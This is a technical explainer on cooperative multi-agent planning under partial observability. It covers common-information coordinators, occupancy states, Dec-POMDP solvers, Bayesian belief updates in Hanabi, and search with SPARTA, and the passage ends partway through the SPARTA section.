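Nayyar and colleagues call their set of assumptions partial history sharing. One is that the shared memory never loses anything, because otherwise the coordinator would forget past observations and could not update its belief by Bayes' rule. Another is that each agent updates its private memory by a fixed protocol, using only its own data. If the update also drew on the shared memory, the coordinator's hidden state would have to include that memory and would grow without limit. For tasks with no fixed end, Arabneydi and Mahajan also require that the private data and the amount shared at each step stay bounded.

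Many patterns of sharing meet these conditions or come close:

| Pattern | Common information | Each agent's private data |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed sharing, $k$ steps | Everything up to $k$ steps ago | Its own observations and actions since then |
| Periodic sharing | Everything up to the last exchange | Its own observations and actions since then |
| Action sharing | Everyone's past actions | All its own observations |
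| Identical information | Every observation | Nothing |
| No sharing | Nothing beyond the rules and the plan | Its own history, or a limited part of it |

If all agents have identical information, a prescription is just an action, and the method reduces to ordinary single-agent planning. Action sharing violates the bounded-memory condition because each agent's list of observations keeps growing, though in problems like the two-device channel a short summary can replace the list. The method assumes a fixed protocol, so it needs an extension for teams whose agents choose when to send messages. The section on deciding when to send a message covers that extension.

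In the tiger problem, one-step delayed sharing raises the average reward over three steps to 8.8, from 5.19 for the best plan without sharing. After two listens, the agents' first sounds are common information. If both came from the left, the public probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.970, and the best prescriptions tell both agents to open the right-hand door whatever they heard last. An agent whose latest sound came from the right gives the left a probability of only 0.85, but listening while its partner opens the door would be worse than opening it too. If the first sounds came from different sides, both agents listen again.

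Longer delays make planning harder. With a delay of $k$ steps in the tiger problem, each agent has up to $k$ private sounds, so the number of prescriptions per agent is $3^{2^k}$. That is 9 for a delay of one step, 81 for two, 6,561 for three and about 43 million for four.

### What happens to the nested beliefs

Agents can compute every level of nested belief from the public belief, so they don't need to store any of those levels. After one listen in the original tiger problem, the public belief is a table of eight probabilities, one for each combination of tiger position, sound heard by agent 1, and sound heard by agent 2. If agent 1 heard the tiger on the left, it keeps the four rows that match and rescales them, which gives the four-row table from the first section. To find out what agent 2 might believe, agent 1 goes back to the eight rows and does the same for each sound agent 2 could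 have heard.

The agents rarely need even these calculations. Agent 1 can't predict agent 2's action, but it knows the exact rule agent 2 uses to choose an action from its private data, and the planner has already accounted for that rule.

For this to work, the coordinator must choose the prescriptions together. If the planner instead fixed one agent's rule, found the other's best reply, and alternated until nothing changed, it could get stuck with a poor pair of rules. In the tiger problem after one listen, for example, both agents could end up opening the right-hand door regardless of what they heard. This earns −15 on average, while both listening earns −2. Yet neither agent can improve the result alone, because listening while the partner opens a door, or opening a different door, is worse still. Nayyar and colleagues call the result of such a search person-by-person optimal. Improving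 on it requires both agents to change their rules together.

The interactive POMDP instead models each level of nested belief directly and stops at a chosen depth. *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs* (Luke Zettlemoyer, Brian Milch and Leslie Kaelbling, 2008) removed the depth limit. Its algorithm stores a finite representation that can generate the belief at any level. In some cases the algorithm can update this representation exactly in constant time, and it uses an approximation if the representation becomes too complex.

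These methods are useful when an agent has to reason about partners that have different goals or have not agreed on a plan with it. Filtering alone doesn't determine what the agents should do. For a team that can agree on its plan in advance, the coordinator is the better starting point because it gives the team an optimal plan without cutting off the nested beliefs at some depth.

### Teams that share nothing during play

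In the original tiger problem, agents learn nothing in common once play starts. The coordinator therefore receives no observations, and its belief depends only on the prescriptions it has issued. A planner can compute the entire sequence of beliefs before the game begins. Dibangoye and colleagues call this belief the occupancy state. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* defines it as a distribution over the state $x$ and the joint history $o$, given the starting distribution and the decision rules so far:

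$$s_t(x, o) = P(x_t = x,\, o_t = o \mid b_0,\, a_{0:t-1})$$

A decision rule $a_t$ is a prescription for every agent, mapping each possible history to an action. Given the rule, the next occupancy state follows with certainty:

$$s_{t+1}(y, (o, u, z)) = \sum_x s_t(x, o)\; p(y, z \mid x, u), \qquad u = a_t(o)$$

After one listen in the tiger problem, the occupancy state is the same eight-row table. Each agent has nine possible rules, so the planner compares 81 pairs. Some of them are:

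| Rule after one listen | Expected reward on that step |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the right-hand door if they heard left, and otherwise listen | −5.81 |
| One opens the door away from its sound, the other listens | −7.5 |
| Both open the door away from their own sound | −12.18 |
| Both open the right-hand door | −15 |

The planner uses the occupancy state to work out each agent's rules. During play, each agent follows its own rules without computing the occupancy state, so the team tracks its members' knowledge explicitly only during planning.

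The values in the table are averages weighted by the occupancy state, so the value of any fixed plan is a linear function of the occupancy state. The best achievable value is the maximum over many such functions, so it is convex and piecewise linear. This lets planners apply what they learn about one occupancy state to others. But occupancy states grow quickly. After both agents have listened ten times, the occupancy state is a table with about two million rows.

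For tasks with no fixed end, Nayyar and colleagues show that the coordinator can use one unchanging rule that maps beliefs to prescriptions. But the belief still changes over time, so an agent with no shared information may need different rules for choosing actions at different steps.

### How large a problem planners can solve

A planner that chooses whole decision rules soon has too many to check. In the tiger problem, the number of joint rules is 9 at the first step, 81 at the second, 6,561 at the third and about 43 million at the fourth. Recent planners avoid this by choosing one small part of the plan at a time.

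The search in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, 2024) builds a tree of partial plans. Each branch sets one agent's action for one history, so a node in the tiger problem has at most three children. The search estimates the best total reward each partial plan could lead to, optimistically assuming that the agents will learn one another's observations at a few points. It extends the plan with the highest estimate and stops when that plan is complete. It also merges histories that lead to the same belief about the state and the teammates' histories. In the tiger problem, hearing left then right is equivalent to hearing right then left, so the two can share an action.

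With 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory, this search solved standard two-agent problems exactly up to these lengths:

| Problem | Steps solved exactly | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 12 | 6 |
| Mars rovers | 9 | 4 |
| Meeting on a small grid | 7 | 6 |
| Meeting on a 3×3 grid | 7 | 5 |
| Pushing boxes together | 5 | 4 |

Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, still describe this family of solvers as the state of the art for exact planning. In their tests, solving the tiger problem took 1 second for eight steps, 6 seconds for nine and 271 seconds for ten. Exact planning is therefore limited to about a dozen steps, even when the world has only two states.

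*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* goes further by choosing the agents' rules one at a time, each given those already chosen, though the agents still act at the same time. Each choice takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions the planner keeps, whereas choosing all the rules together can take double-exponential time. Within an hour on one processor core, the method handled two-agent problems of 100 steps and ten-step problems with up to seven agents. The version that chose all the rules together ran out of time on the three-agent tiger problem.

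Although the paper's title refers to optimal solutions, the method is guaranteed to reach them only in the limit of unlimited running time, and some of the reported values are below the optimum. For the two-agent tiger problem over 20 steps, the best reported value is 30.37. A team can get 4 × 5.19 + 12.22 = 32.98 by playing the three-step plan from the first section four times and then the optimal eight-step plan, for which Al-Husseini and colleagues report a value of 12.22. The plans can be played in sequence because an agent that discards its old sounds is back to even odds on where the tiger is. With five agents, the reported value for eight steps is −5.43, although playing the reported four-step plan twice would earn 7.68.

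Planners can also accept an approximate plan and bound the loss. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) lets each agent act only on its last few observations. It computes an upper bound on the optimal value by assuming that the agents periodically learn the true state. For 100 steps of box pushing, the plan earns 2433.5 against an upper bound of 2453.4, so it is within 1% of optimal. The gap is much wider for 50 steps of the tiger problem, where the plan earns 81.0 against a bound of 101.3. Repeating short plans, as described above, does better on that problem, earning 84.9.

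A small problem can therefore be harder than a large one. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) varied how many memory states each agent could use in the tiger problem. Over 100 steps, agents with one memory state scored −123, and those with two, three and four scored 120, 145 and 152, still below the 170.9 that other planners reach. Box pushing and the Mars rovers have far more states, actions and observations, but agents there need little memory. Because a problem's size is a poor guide to how hard planning will be, it is worth running the tests in the previous section first.

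### Common knowledge from overlapping views

Agents that can't send messages may still gain common information by seeing the same things. Christian Schroeder de Witt, Jakob Foerster and colleagues used this in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Suppose all agents know that each of them sees everything within a fixed distance, without error. If two agents can see each other, each can work out which objects the other sees.

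Two robots stand on a line at positions 0 and 6, and each can see 9 units in both directions. Boxes lie at −5, 4 and 12. The first robot sees the boxes at −5 and 4, and the second sees those at 4 and 12. Each can calculate that the other sees the box at 4, that the other has made the same calculation, and so on at every level. That box is common information, while each of the other boxes is private to the robot that sees it. A third robot at position 15 would see the second robot but not the first, so all three would have less common information than the second and third do as a pair.

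Schroeder de Witt and colleagues train a hierarchy of policies for groups of agents. Each group's policy uses only what all its members know in common. It either selects a joint action for the group or leaves the decision to smaller groups, which may have more knowledge in common. At the lowest level, each agent acts on its own observations. The agents can execute the hierarchy without communicating because each one independently computes the same group decisions, including any random choices if they share a random seed.

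This coordinator can only choose a joint action or delegate, whereas the one Nayyar and colleagues describe chooses among all prescriptions, the rules that map each agent's private observations to actions. With two agents, three actions each and four private observations each, this coordinator has nine joint actions plus the option to delegate, compared with 6,561 pairs of prescriptions. The restriction makes learning practical, but the group policy can't specify how agents should use their private observations while it coordinates them.

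The method outperformed the alternatives in a matrix game designed to require coordination and in StarCraft II battles. The matrix game is the clearer evidence, because Ellis and colleagues' open-loop agents did well in several of the standard StarCraft battles.

### Where the approach breaks down

**There may be little common information.** Al-Husseini and colleagues compared teams that never share, teams that can share at some steps and teams that always share:

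| Task | Steps | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Medical evacuation at sea | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

Sharing information helps a great deal in the tiger problem but hardly at all in firefighting. It can also make planning faster. For ten steps of the tiger problem, the solver took 271 seconds without sharing and less than a second with either kind of sharing. The coordinator saves the most computation when the agents share a lot of information, so it helps least for teams that share little, which most need help with planning.

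**The number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the private data.** An agent with $|A|$ actions and $m$ possible private histories has $|A|^m$ prescriptions. A Hanabi player may be looking at any of millions of hands, so listing every prescription is infeasible. The next section describes how researchers scaled the public belief to Hanabi without listing them. Each additional agent multiplies the number of options. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) reduces this growth for interchangeable agents by tracking only how many agents follow each policy, not which ones. With five agents and nine policies, there are 59,049 possible assignments but only 1,287 different sets of counts.

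**The worst case is intractable.** Finding a team's best plan for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess the right answer. NEXP is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P equals NP. The single-agent version is easier. It is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

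The coordinator approach is consistent with this result because its single-agent problem can be exponentially larger than the original. Finding a plan within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-hard. For tasks with no fixed end, finding the optimal plan is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

**Every agent must follow the same plan.** If two plans are equally good, the agents need a rule for choosing between them. Otherwise each could follow a different plan and misread the other's actions. The same happens if one agent has a software fault or an outdated model of the task. The others keep updating a public belief that is no longer correct, and they can be certain of the mistake only if they observe something that the plan makes impossible. The public belief gives that observation a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule cannot update the belief.

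## Updating a shared belief from a teammate's actions

A coordinator can't list every prescription in Hanabi, and it can't list every deal either, because two players can start with any of about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands. The Bayesian Action Decoder, from Foerster and colleagues, was the first method to make the coordinator's approach work at that size. It uses a neural network to produce the prescriptions, samples a few thousand hands instead of listing them all, and stores its belief about each card separately.

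Poker programs use the same kind of belief. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces it to two separate needs. Control theorists wanted dynamic programming for teams, and game theorists wanted to split a game with hidden information into smaller games. In Texas hold'em the belief is easy to store, because a player can hold only 1,326 different hands. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) explains that larger games are harder because a planner that works from the public belief spreads its computation over every hand the belief allows, though only one of them is the actual hand.

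### One hint, three rules

A single update can be worked out by hand. Agent 1 sees agent 2's card, but agent 2 doesn't. Their shared belief is that the card is red with probability 0.5, blue with probability 0.3 and green with probability 0.2. Agent 1 can either give a hint, which has no literal meaning, or stay silent. They have agreed that agent 1 hints if the card is red or blue.

Agent 1 hints. A green card would have led to silence, so agent 2 removes green and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.8. The result is 0.625 for red and 0.375 for blue. Under other agreements the same hint leads to a different belief:

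| Agreed rule | Red, blue, green after a hint | Red, blue, green after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Hint if red or blue | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Hint always | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Cannot happen |
| Hint only if green | 0, 0, 1 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |

Agent 2 sees the same hint in all three rows. The rows differ in the actions agent 1 would have taken if agent 2 had held a different card. Foerster and colleagues call these the counterfactual actions. If agent 1 would give the same hint whatever the card is, the hint carries no information about the card.

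In general, let $\Pi$ be the public belief, $\gamma$ the prescription, $u$ the action everyone saw, and $f$ a private observation the acting agent might have had. The new belief is

$$\Pi'(f) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\gamma(f) = u]\;\Pi(f)}{\sum_{g} \mathbb{1}[\gamma(g) = u]\;\Pi(g)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prescription yields the observed action for that observation, and 0 otherwise. So the update rules out every possibility that would have led to a different action and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A learner therefore can't judge an action without considering the prescription that produced it, because two prescriptions that choose the same action for the card agent 2 actually holds can leave the team with different beliefs, and so with different prospects on later turns.

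### Drawing a prescription that both players know

Foerster and colleagues use a neural network as the coordinator. The public state consists of the public belief and everything all players can see: the stacks, discards, tokens and last move.

The network takes this public state and one private observation, and outputs a probability for each action. For a fixed public state, it is therefore a rule that maps each private observation to action probabilities. This randomness can stop a teammate from inferring the observation from the action. Early in training, for example, the network might hint with probability one half whatever the colour, so Agent 2 would learn nothing from a hint even if it knew the network perfectly.

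Agents need randomness to discover good actions while learning, but their teammates need definite rules to interpret those actions. The Bayesian Action Decoder provides both through a random seed that the players share before the game. The seed determines in advance whether each colour leads to a hint, so it selects one of $2^3 = 8$ deterministic rules, and both players know which one. Agent 1's action is informative under six of these rules, all except "always hint" and "never hint". Over many draws, agent 1 still hints half the time for each colour, so the team explores as widely as before.

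Hu and Foerster (2019) show in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that without this device, when agents explore by sometimes acting at random, each update keeps part of the old belief. Suppose agent 1 follows the red-or-blue rule but picks at random between hinting and silence one time in five. A hint now gives probabilities of 0.608, 0.365 and 0.027, so agent 2 can no longer rule out green. If agent 1 always acts at random, its actions don't change agent 2's belief.

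There are far too many prescriptions to give each its own probability, so the network draws the action for each private observation independently:

$$P(\gamma \mid \Pi) = \prod_{f} P(\gamma(f) \mid \Pi, f)$$

With $|A|$ actions and $m$ possible private observations, this needs only $|A| \times m$ numbers. In Hanabi, the players don't compute even all of these, because they run the network only on the hand they see and on the imagined hands needed for the belief update.

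### Storing each card separately

Foerster and colleagues find the hands that fit an action by sampling 3,000 hands from the public belief per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

They don't store the surviving hands. The belief holds a separate distribution for each of the ten cards in the two hands, which takes about 250 probabilities. For each possible identity $c$ of the card in slot $i$, the method keeps a running likelihood $L_i(c)$ and multiplies it after every action by this fraction:

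$$\frac{\text{sampled hands with } c \text{ in slot } i \text{ that yield the observed action}}{\text{sampled hands with } c \text{ in slot } i}$$

Suppose 600 of the sampled hands have a red 1 in the newest slot, and the prescription maps 540 of them to the hint the player just gave. The likelihood of a red 1 in that slot falls to 0.9 of its old value. If the prescription maps 50 of the 500 hands with a blue 4 in that slot to the same hint, the likelihood of a blue 4 falls to 0.1 of its old value.

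Separate distributions can contradict one another. Suppose hints have identified a player's first card as the white 5, the only one in the deck, and the player then draws a new card. Leaving the teammate's hand aside, let the white 5, a red 1 and a blue 2 be the only cards not yet accounted for. Counting alone gives each a probability of 1/3 in the new slot, although the white 5 can't be there. The correction subtracts from the supply of each card the number of copies that the other slots probably hold, and repeats:

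$$B_i^{k+1}(c) \propto \Big(C(c) - \sum_{j \neq i} B_j^{k}(c)\Big) \times M_i(c) \times L_i(c)$$

Here $C(c)$ is the number of copies of card $c$ not yet accounted for, and $M_i(c)$ is 1 if the hints allow $c$ in slot $i$ and 0 if they don't. In the example, one round takes the white 5 in the new slot to 1 − 1 = 0 and leaves the red 1 and blue 2 at one half each.

Foerster and colleagues compare three versions of the belief. V0 uses only card counts and hints, V1 adds the correction, and V2 also includes the likelihoods from teammates' actions. V0 and V1 are grounded beliefs. For stability, the researchers mix 1% of V1 into V2. This also keeps the probability of any card that V1 still allows above zero, which matters because Bayes' rule could never raise it from zero. Even with the correction, some sampled hands can be illegal, so the program draws five times as many as it needs and uses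 the first 3,000 that the deck could produce.

Little of this transfers directly to another task, because a designer would have to rewrite the counts and the hint mask. Hu and Foerster list the method's reliance on expert knowledge of the game as one of its drawbacks, along with the sampling.

### What the separate cards leave out

The self-consistency correction accounts for the supply of cards in the deck, but it doesn't help when an action links two cards. An example with a different rule for the two agents will show this.

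Agent 2 now holds two cards, each red with probability 0.8 and blue with 0.2, independently. Agent 1 hints if the two match. After a hint, the matching hands are the only ones left:

| Agent 2's hand | Before the hint | Exact belief after | Separate cards after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | 0.64 | 0.941 | 0.886 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Both blue | 0.04 | 0.059 | 0.003 |

Each card is red with probability 0.941 under both beliefs, so the separate distributions are individually correct. Multiplied together, however, they put 11% on hands that the hint has just excluded. The error becomes serious when agent 2 learns that its first card is blue. The second card must then also be blue, but the belief that treats the cards separately still gives it a 0.941 probability of being red. Later updates sample hands from this belief, so the error carries over into them.

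How often such links arise in Hanabi depends on the conventions the players develop, and a team that trains with a factorised belief has a reason to avoid conventions that this belief can't represent. The team may therefore never learn some useful conventions, which is harder to detect than a wrong probability.

### The results in Hanabi

In two-player games, Foerster and colleagues compared their agent with two hand-written programs, SmartBot and FireFlower, and with two recurrent agents. Each learning agent played 100,000 test games.

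| Agent | Belief supplied as input | Recurrent memory | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | – | – | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower | – | – | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Recurrent (V0) | Counts and hints | Yes | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| Recurrent (V1) | Counts and hints, corrected | Yes | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | Also teammates' actions | No | 24.174 | 58.6% |

The table only partly supports Foerster and colleagues' conclusion that computing an explicit belief works better than leaving beliefs implicit in a recurrent network. Both recurrent agents received an explicit belief computed from the hints, so they needed memory only for what hints and plays signalled beyond their literal content. They are hybrids, and the experiment includes no agent that had to do all its tracking implicitly. The decoder's network relies only on explicit tracking, since it has no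 recurrent layer and everything it knows about the past comes from the belief and the open cards.

The two recurrent agents differ only in the belief they receive, and moving from V0 to V1 added 0.297 points. Moving from V1 to the full method added another 0.255, so better bookkeeping of the literal hints helped at least as much as all the later changes combined. The second gain is harder to interpret because the full method changes the belief, the type of network and the way the agents explore all at once. Some of that gain may come from the shared seed.

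To measure the value of conventions, Foerster and colleagues tested how well each version of the belief predicted the true hands in games between decoder agents. They estimated that roughly 40% of the information came through conventions. Elsewhere they describe the same result as 40% less uncertainty about the hands, which is a different quantity, so the figure is best treated as approximate. The result doesn't show how much of this information a recurrent network would have picked up.

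Some of the conventions are easy to see in the printed games. A hint of "red" or "yellow" usually means that the teammate's newest card is playable, whatever its colour, and the teammate plays that card next in more than 80% of cases. Players know least about their newest card, so the hint is an efficient use of a token. The agents also sometimes play a card that doesn't fit, giving up a life to pass on information.

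David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, looked through some of the games and found a convention that works like the silence in the three-colour example. The agents are so quick to protect a teammate's newest card when it is a 5, or the last copy of a card, that almost any other move tells the teammate that it is neither. The teammate doesn't draw this inference when both players know that the teammate has a safer card to discard. Wu also found a late hint that shifted the teammate's belief away from the truth, and the teammate then discarded a useful 4. Wu guessed that the conventions were less settled in the endgame because mistakes there matter little on average, so training does little to correct them.

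The decoder's average of 24.174 includes points from games in which the team lost all three lives. If those games score zero, its average is 23.92, slightly below the 23.97 of a plain recurrent agent that Hu and Foerster trained as a baseline, which also received the V0 belief. This comparison is slightly unfair to the decoder, which was trained under the more lenient rule. The gap to current systems is much larger. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 24.654 and 77.5% perfect games with a learned belief and search during play, and Fan and Farina's transformer plays perfect games even more often.

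### A game with nine rules

Hanabi is too large for anyone to know the best possible score, so researchers can use smaller games to measure how much the approximations lower the score. In *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) use the Tiny Hanabi Suite, six games by Neil Burch and Nolan Bard. In each game, two players get one card each and act once, the second after seeing what the first did. They report that the Bayesian Action Decoder can't solve game E, which has two possible cards per player and three actions.

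In game E, player 1 sees card I or card II and chooses A, B or C. Player 2 then sees its own card and player 1's action, and replies. If player 1 chooses B, player 2 can always earn 8 without knowing anything about player 1's card. After A or C the team can earn 10, but the right reply usually depends on what player 1 holds. Player 1 has only nine prescriptions, and with the best replies from player 2 they are worth:

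| | Card II: A | Card II: B | Card II: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Card I: A** | 5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| **Card I: B** | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
| **Card I: C** | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The best plan is for player 1 to play C with card I and A with card II. Player 2 can then tell the card from the action, and the team always earns 10 points. A team that has settled on A with card I and B with card II earns 9. Changing player 1's action for just one card gives 8, 9, 5 or 7.5, none of which is an improvement, so the team has to change both actions to reach 10. Player 2 must also learn which card A and C each indicate, and until it does, B is the safest choice for both cards.

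Foerster and colleagues had tried a version of their method on a matrix game of the same design, where players can score up to 8 points without communicating and up to 10 by communicating. Hu and Foerster say this version averaged around 9.5 points.

The problem comes from drawing each entry of a prescription independently, not from factorising the belief. Storing the cards separately loses nothing here, because each player has a single card, the two cards are independent, and player 1's action depends only on player 1's card. The version in the matrix game also used exact beliefs. The network can still represent the best rule, since it can give any deterministic rule a probability of one. But training adjusts each entry according to how well it does on average with the current mixture of the other entries, so it can stop at a rule that can be improved only by changing several entries at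 once.

Sokota and colleagues first checked that the public belief itself was sound. Ordinary Q-learning over public beliefs and whole prescriptions solved all six tiny games, while five standard multi-agent methods each solved between one and four.

### Comparing whole prescriptions

That kind of Q-learning needs a table entry for every prescription, so for larger games Sokota and colleagues built cooperative approximate policy iteration, or CAPI. It keeps the decoder's way of drawing prescriptions and adds a search over the results. At each public belief, CAPI proceeds as follows:

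1. The policy proposes a large number of complete prescriptions, 10,000 in the experiments.
2. For each one, the program computes the expected immediate reward, every public observation that could follow, and the new public belief after each of them.
3. A second network estimates the value of those beliefs. The prescription's score is its immediate reward plus the average of these estimates.
4. The team plays the prescription with the highest score, apart from occasional random choices for exploration.
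5. Training moves the policy towards the winning prescription and the value network towards its score.

CAPI scores a prescription as a whole, so it can switch from the 9-point plan in game E to the 10-point plan in one step. It also tracks the belief without assuming that a player's pieces of private information are independent.

The first test, Trade Comm, is a pure communication problem. Each of two players gets one of 12 items. They take turns sending one of 12 signals, and then each privately requests a trade. The team earns 1 point if both requests name the right items and nothing otherwise. Without communication, the best possible average score is 1/144. CAPI found a perfect policy in 30 of 32 runs. None of five other learning methods did so in any of 32 runs, although each had up to 24 hours and 100 million episodes.

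The size of this game suggests why search helps. Player 1 has $12^{12}$, or about 8.9 trillion, ways to assign signals to items, and about 479 million of them, or one in 18,600, give every item its own signal. If an untrained policy proposed prescriptions uniformly at random, a batch of 10,000 would contain at least one of these perfect codes about 42% of the time, and the search could recognise it. A learner that changes one signal at a time would usually switch to a signal that already stands for another item.

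The second test was a simplified version of bridge with more than 50,000 states, in which the players' bids both describe their hands and settle the contract. CAPI found an optimal policy in 18 of 32 runs, and the other methods never did. Sokota and colleagues didn't run the Bayesian Action Decoder on either game, so the only direct evidence against it comes from game E.

CAPI gets its accuracy by storing an action distribution for every private state that the public belief allows, which makes it too large for full Hanabi. The CAPI paper describes the method as more correct but less scalable than the decoder, and expresses hope for a single method with both strengths.

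Sampling the entries of a prescription independently does little harm if the designer can compare whole prescriptions afterwards. Storing beliefs about each card independently loses information that no later search can recover, although Foerster and colleagues found that a team can still play well without it.

### How a designer would notice the error

The update rule provides a test that needs no exact belief for comparison. When a teammate follows the prescription, the true hand always survives the deletion, and the rescaling can only raise its probability:

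$$\Pi'(f_{\text{true}}) = \frac{\Pi(f_{\text{true}})}{P(u)} \geq \Pi(f_{\text{true}})$$

The designer can record the true hands in test games and log the probability that the belief gives them before and after each action. Any drop in that probability must come from an approximation or from a teammate that departed from the rule. In the matching-cards example, if both cards are blue, exact inference raises the probability of the true hand from 0.04 to 0.059, while tracking the cards separately lowers it to 0.003. The test has to use the whole hand, because the probability of a single card's true identity can fall even under exact inference. Wu's misleading hint could therefore have been bad luck. Drawing a new card also lowers the probability of the whole hand, so the comparison should cover only the action.

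Cross-entropy over the whole hand is a better measure of a belief than the calibration of each card's probabilities. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true hand. In the same example, the separate-card probabilities are well calibrated, since cards with a 0.941 probability of being red are red 94.1% of the time. But their cross-entropy is 0.447, twice the exact belief's 0.224.

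In *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* (Sokota, Hu and colleagues, 2022), this measure served to compare beliefs in full-sized Hanabi, where the gap to a belief from counts and hints indicates whether the tracking works at all. They trained a network to predict the hands one card at a time, each given the cards before it, with settings taken from *Learned Belief Search* (2021). A network of this kind can represent links between cards. The table gives the cross-entropy per card, where lower is better:

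| Situation | Counts and hints | Learned belief | Learned belief, retrained at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players follow a fixed policy | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Both players revise their policies during play | 2.12 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

The learned belief loses accuracy in the second row because it doesn't account for the revised policies. Briefly retraining it at each step on samples that follow the revised policy recovers most of the loss. The right-hand column also shows that the middle column was not the best achievable, which a comparison with counts and hints alone would not have shown.

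An inaccurate belief can also make a team overconfident. In the same experiments, the players' agreed policy averaged 24.23, and they used the belief to search for improvements on it during play. Searching with an exact belief raised the average to 24.62. Searching with the learned belief raised it only to 24.35 and greatly overestimated the improvement throughout the game. That error came from the outdated policy, but a belief that leaves out links between cards could mislead a search in the same way. A designer can check for overconfidence by comparing the gain the agents predict with the gain in actual scores.

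None of these checks will detect a poor set of prescriptions, because a team can track its beliefs perfectly while following a plan that scores only 9 points. To detect one, the designer needs a version of the task small enough to solve by brute force, and should train from several random starts. If the small version is also meant to test the belief, each player should hold at least two pieces of private information, because a factorised belief would score perfectly in Game E, where each player holds one card.

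## Searching with a belief during play

An explicit belief is also useful after training ends. An agent can sample possible situations from it, simulate the outcome of each available action, and choose the action with the best average result. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of search to Hanabi with a method called SPARTA. The agents first agree on a blueprint policy, which can be any complete way of playing, and then search for better moves during the game.

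### When one agent searches

In the simpler version of SPARTA, one agent searches and everyone else follows the blueprint throughout:

1. The searching agent keeps a list of every hand it could be holding, with a probability for each.
2. When a teammate acts, the agent works out what the blueprint would have done for each hand on the list. It deletes the hands that would have led to a different action, as in the update in the previous section.
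3. On its own turn, the agent samples hands from the list. For each legal action, it simulates the rest of the game, with everyone (itself included) following the blueprint after that action. Each simulated game is a rollout.
4. It averages the final scores for each action. If the best action beats the blueprint's by more than 0.05 points, the agent plays it. Otherwise, it plays the blueprint's action.

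In the earlier three-colour example, agent 1 hints when agent 2's card is red or blue. After a hint, agent 2 assigns probability 0.625 to red and 0.375 to blue. Suppose the blueprint action is to discard the card, and the rollouts average 22.5 points for discarding, 24 for playing a red card and 21 for playing a blue one. Playing the card is then worth 0.625 × 24 + 0.375 × 21 = 22.875 points, which is 0.375 more than discarding. This gain is above the threshold, so agent 2 plays the card.

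Agent 1 may misread this move, because it interprets every action as if it followed the blueprint. The search is still valid because the simulated partner follows the same blueprint and makes the same mistake in the rollouts, so the average score already reflects any points lost.

To save computation, the agent gives each action at least 100 rollouts, then drops any action that falls more than two standard deviations behind the best. Together with the threshold, this cuts the number of rollouts about tenfold. The threshold also raised scores when rollouts were plentiful, which is surprising because even a small real gain should be worth taking. Lerer and colleagues suggest that the blueprint's moves may leave later searches more room for improvement.

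### Why it is harder for everyone to search

Suppose agent 1 also searches. Its rollouts show that silence is better than a hint when the card is red, so it hints only if the card is blue. After a hint, agent 2 still assumes that agent 1 follows the agreed rule, so it gives red a probability of 0.625 and plays the card, which is certainly blue. The team's expected score is then 21 points, whereas the blueprint's discard would have earned 22.5. Agent 1 also made a mistake, because it chose its move expecting agent 2 to discard.

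Lerer and colleagues tested this kind of independent search with SmartBot, which averaged 22.99 in their two-player games. With no threshold, two searching players averaged about 14 points. A threshold of 0.2 gave the best result, 24.18, slightly below the 24.21 the team gets when only one player searches.

The full multi-agent version of SPARTA keeps the beliefs correct by having each player reproduce its teammate's search. The players agree in advance on the blueprint, the search procedure and the random seed. When agent 1 acts, agent 2 doesn't know which hand agent 1 sees, so it runs agent 1's search for every hand that agent 1 might see. It then deletes the hands for which the search would have chosen a different action. Agent 1 does the same calculation, even though it can see the actual hand, because both players need the same list of possible hands for later searches.

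A five-card Hanabi hand has at most $25^5$, or about 9.8 million, ordered combinations of cards, so a single move early in the game could require nearly 10 million searches. Lerer and colleagues limit the computation in two ways. First, the players set a maximum number of hands for which they will reproduce a search. Second, they can postpone the work, so that at least one player can always search. Agent 1 may search on the first move, when the list of possible hands is longest, while agent 2 follows the blueprint until hints and plays have shortened the list enough to reproduce that search. Both players can tell when this happens, because the length of the list depends only on common information.

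The table shows the effect of the limit with SmartBot as the blueprint. A limit of zero is the same as single-agent search.

| Maximum hands | Moves with search | Rollouts per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56.2% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65.1% | 13 million | 24.40 |
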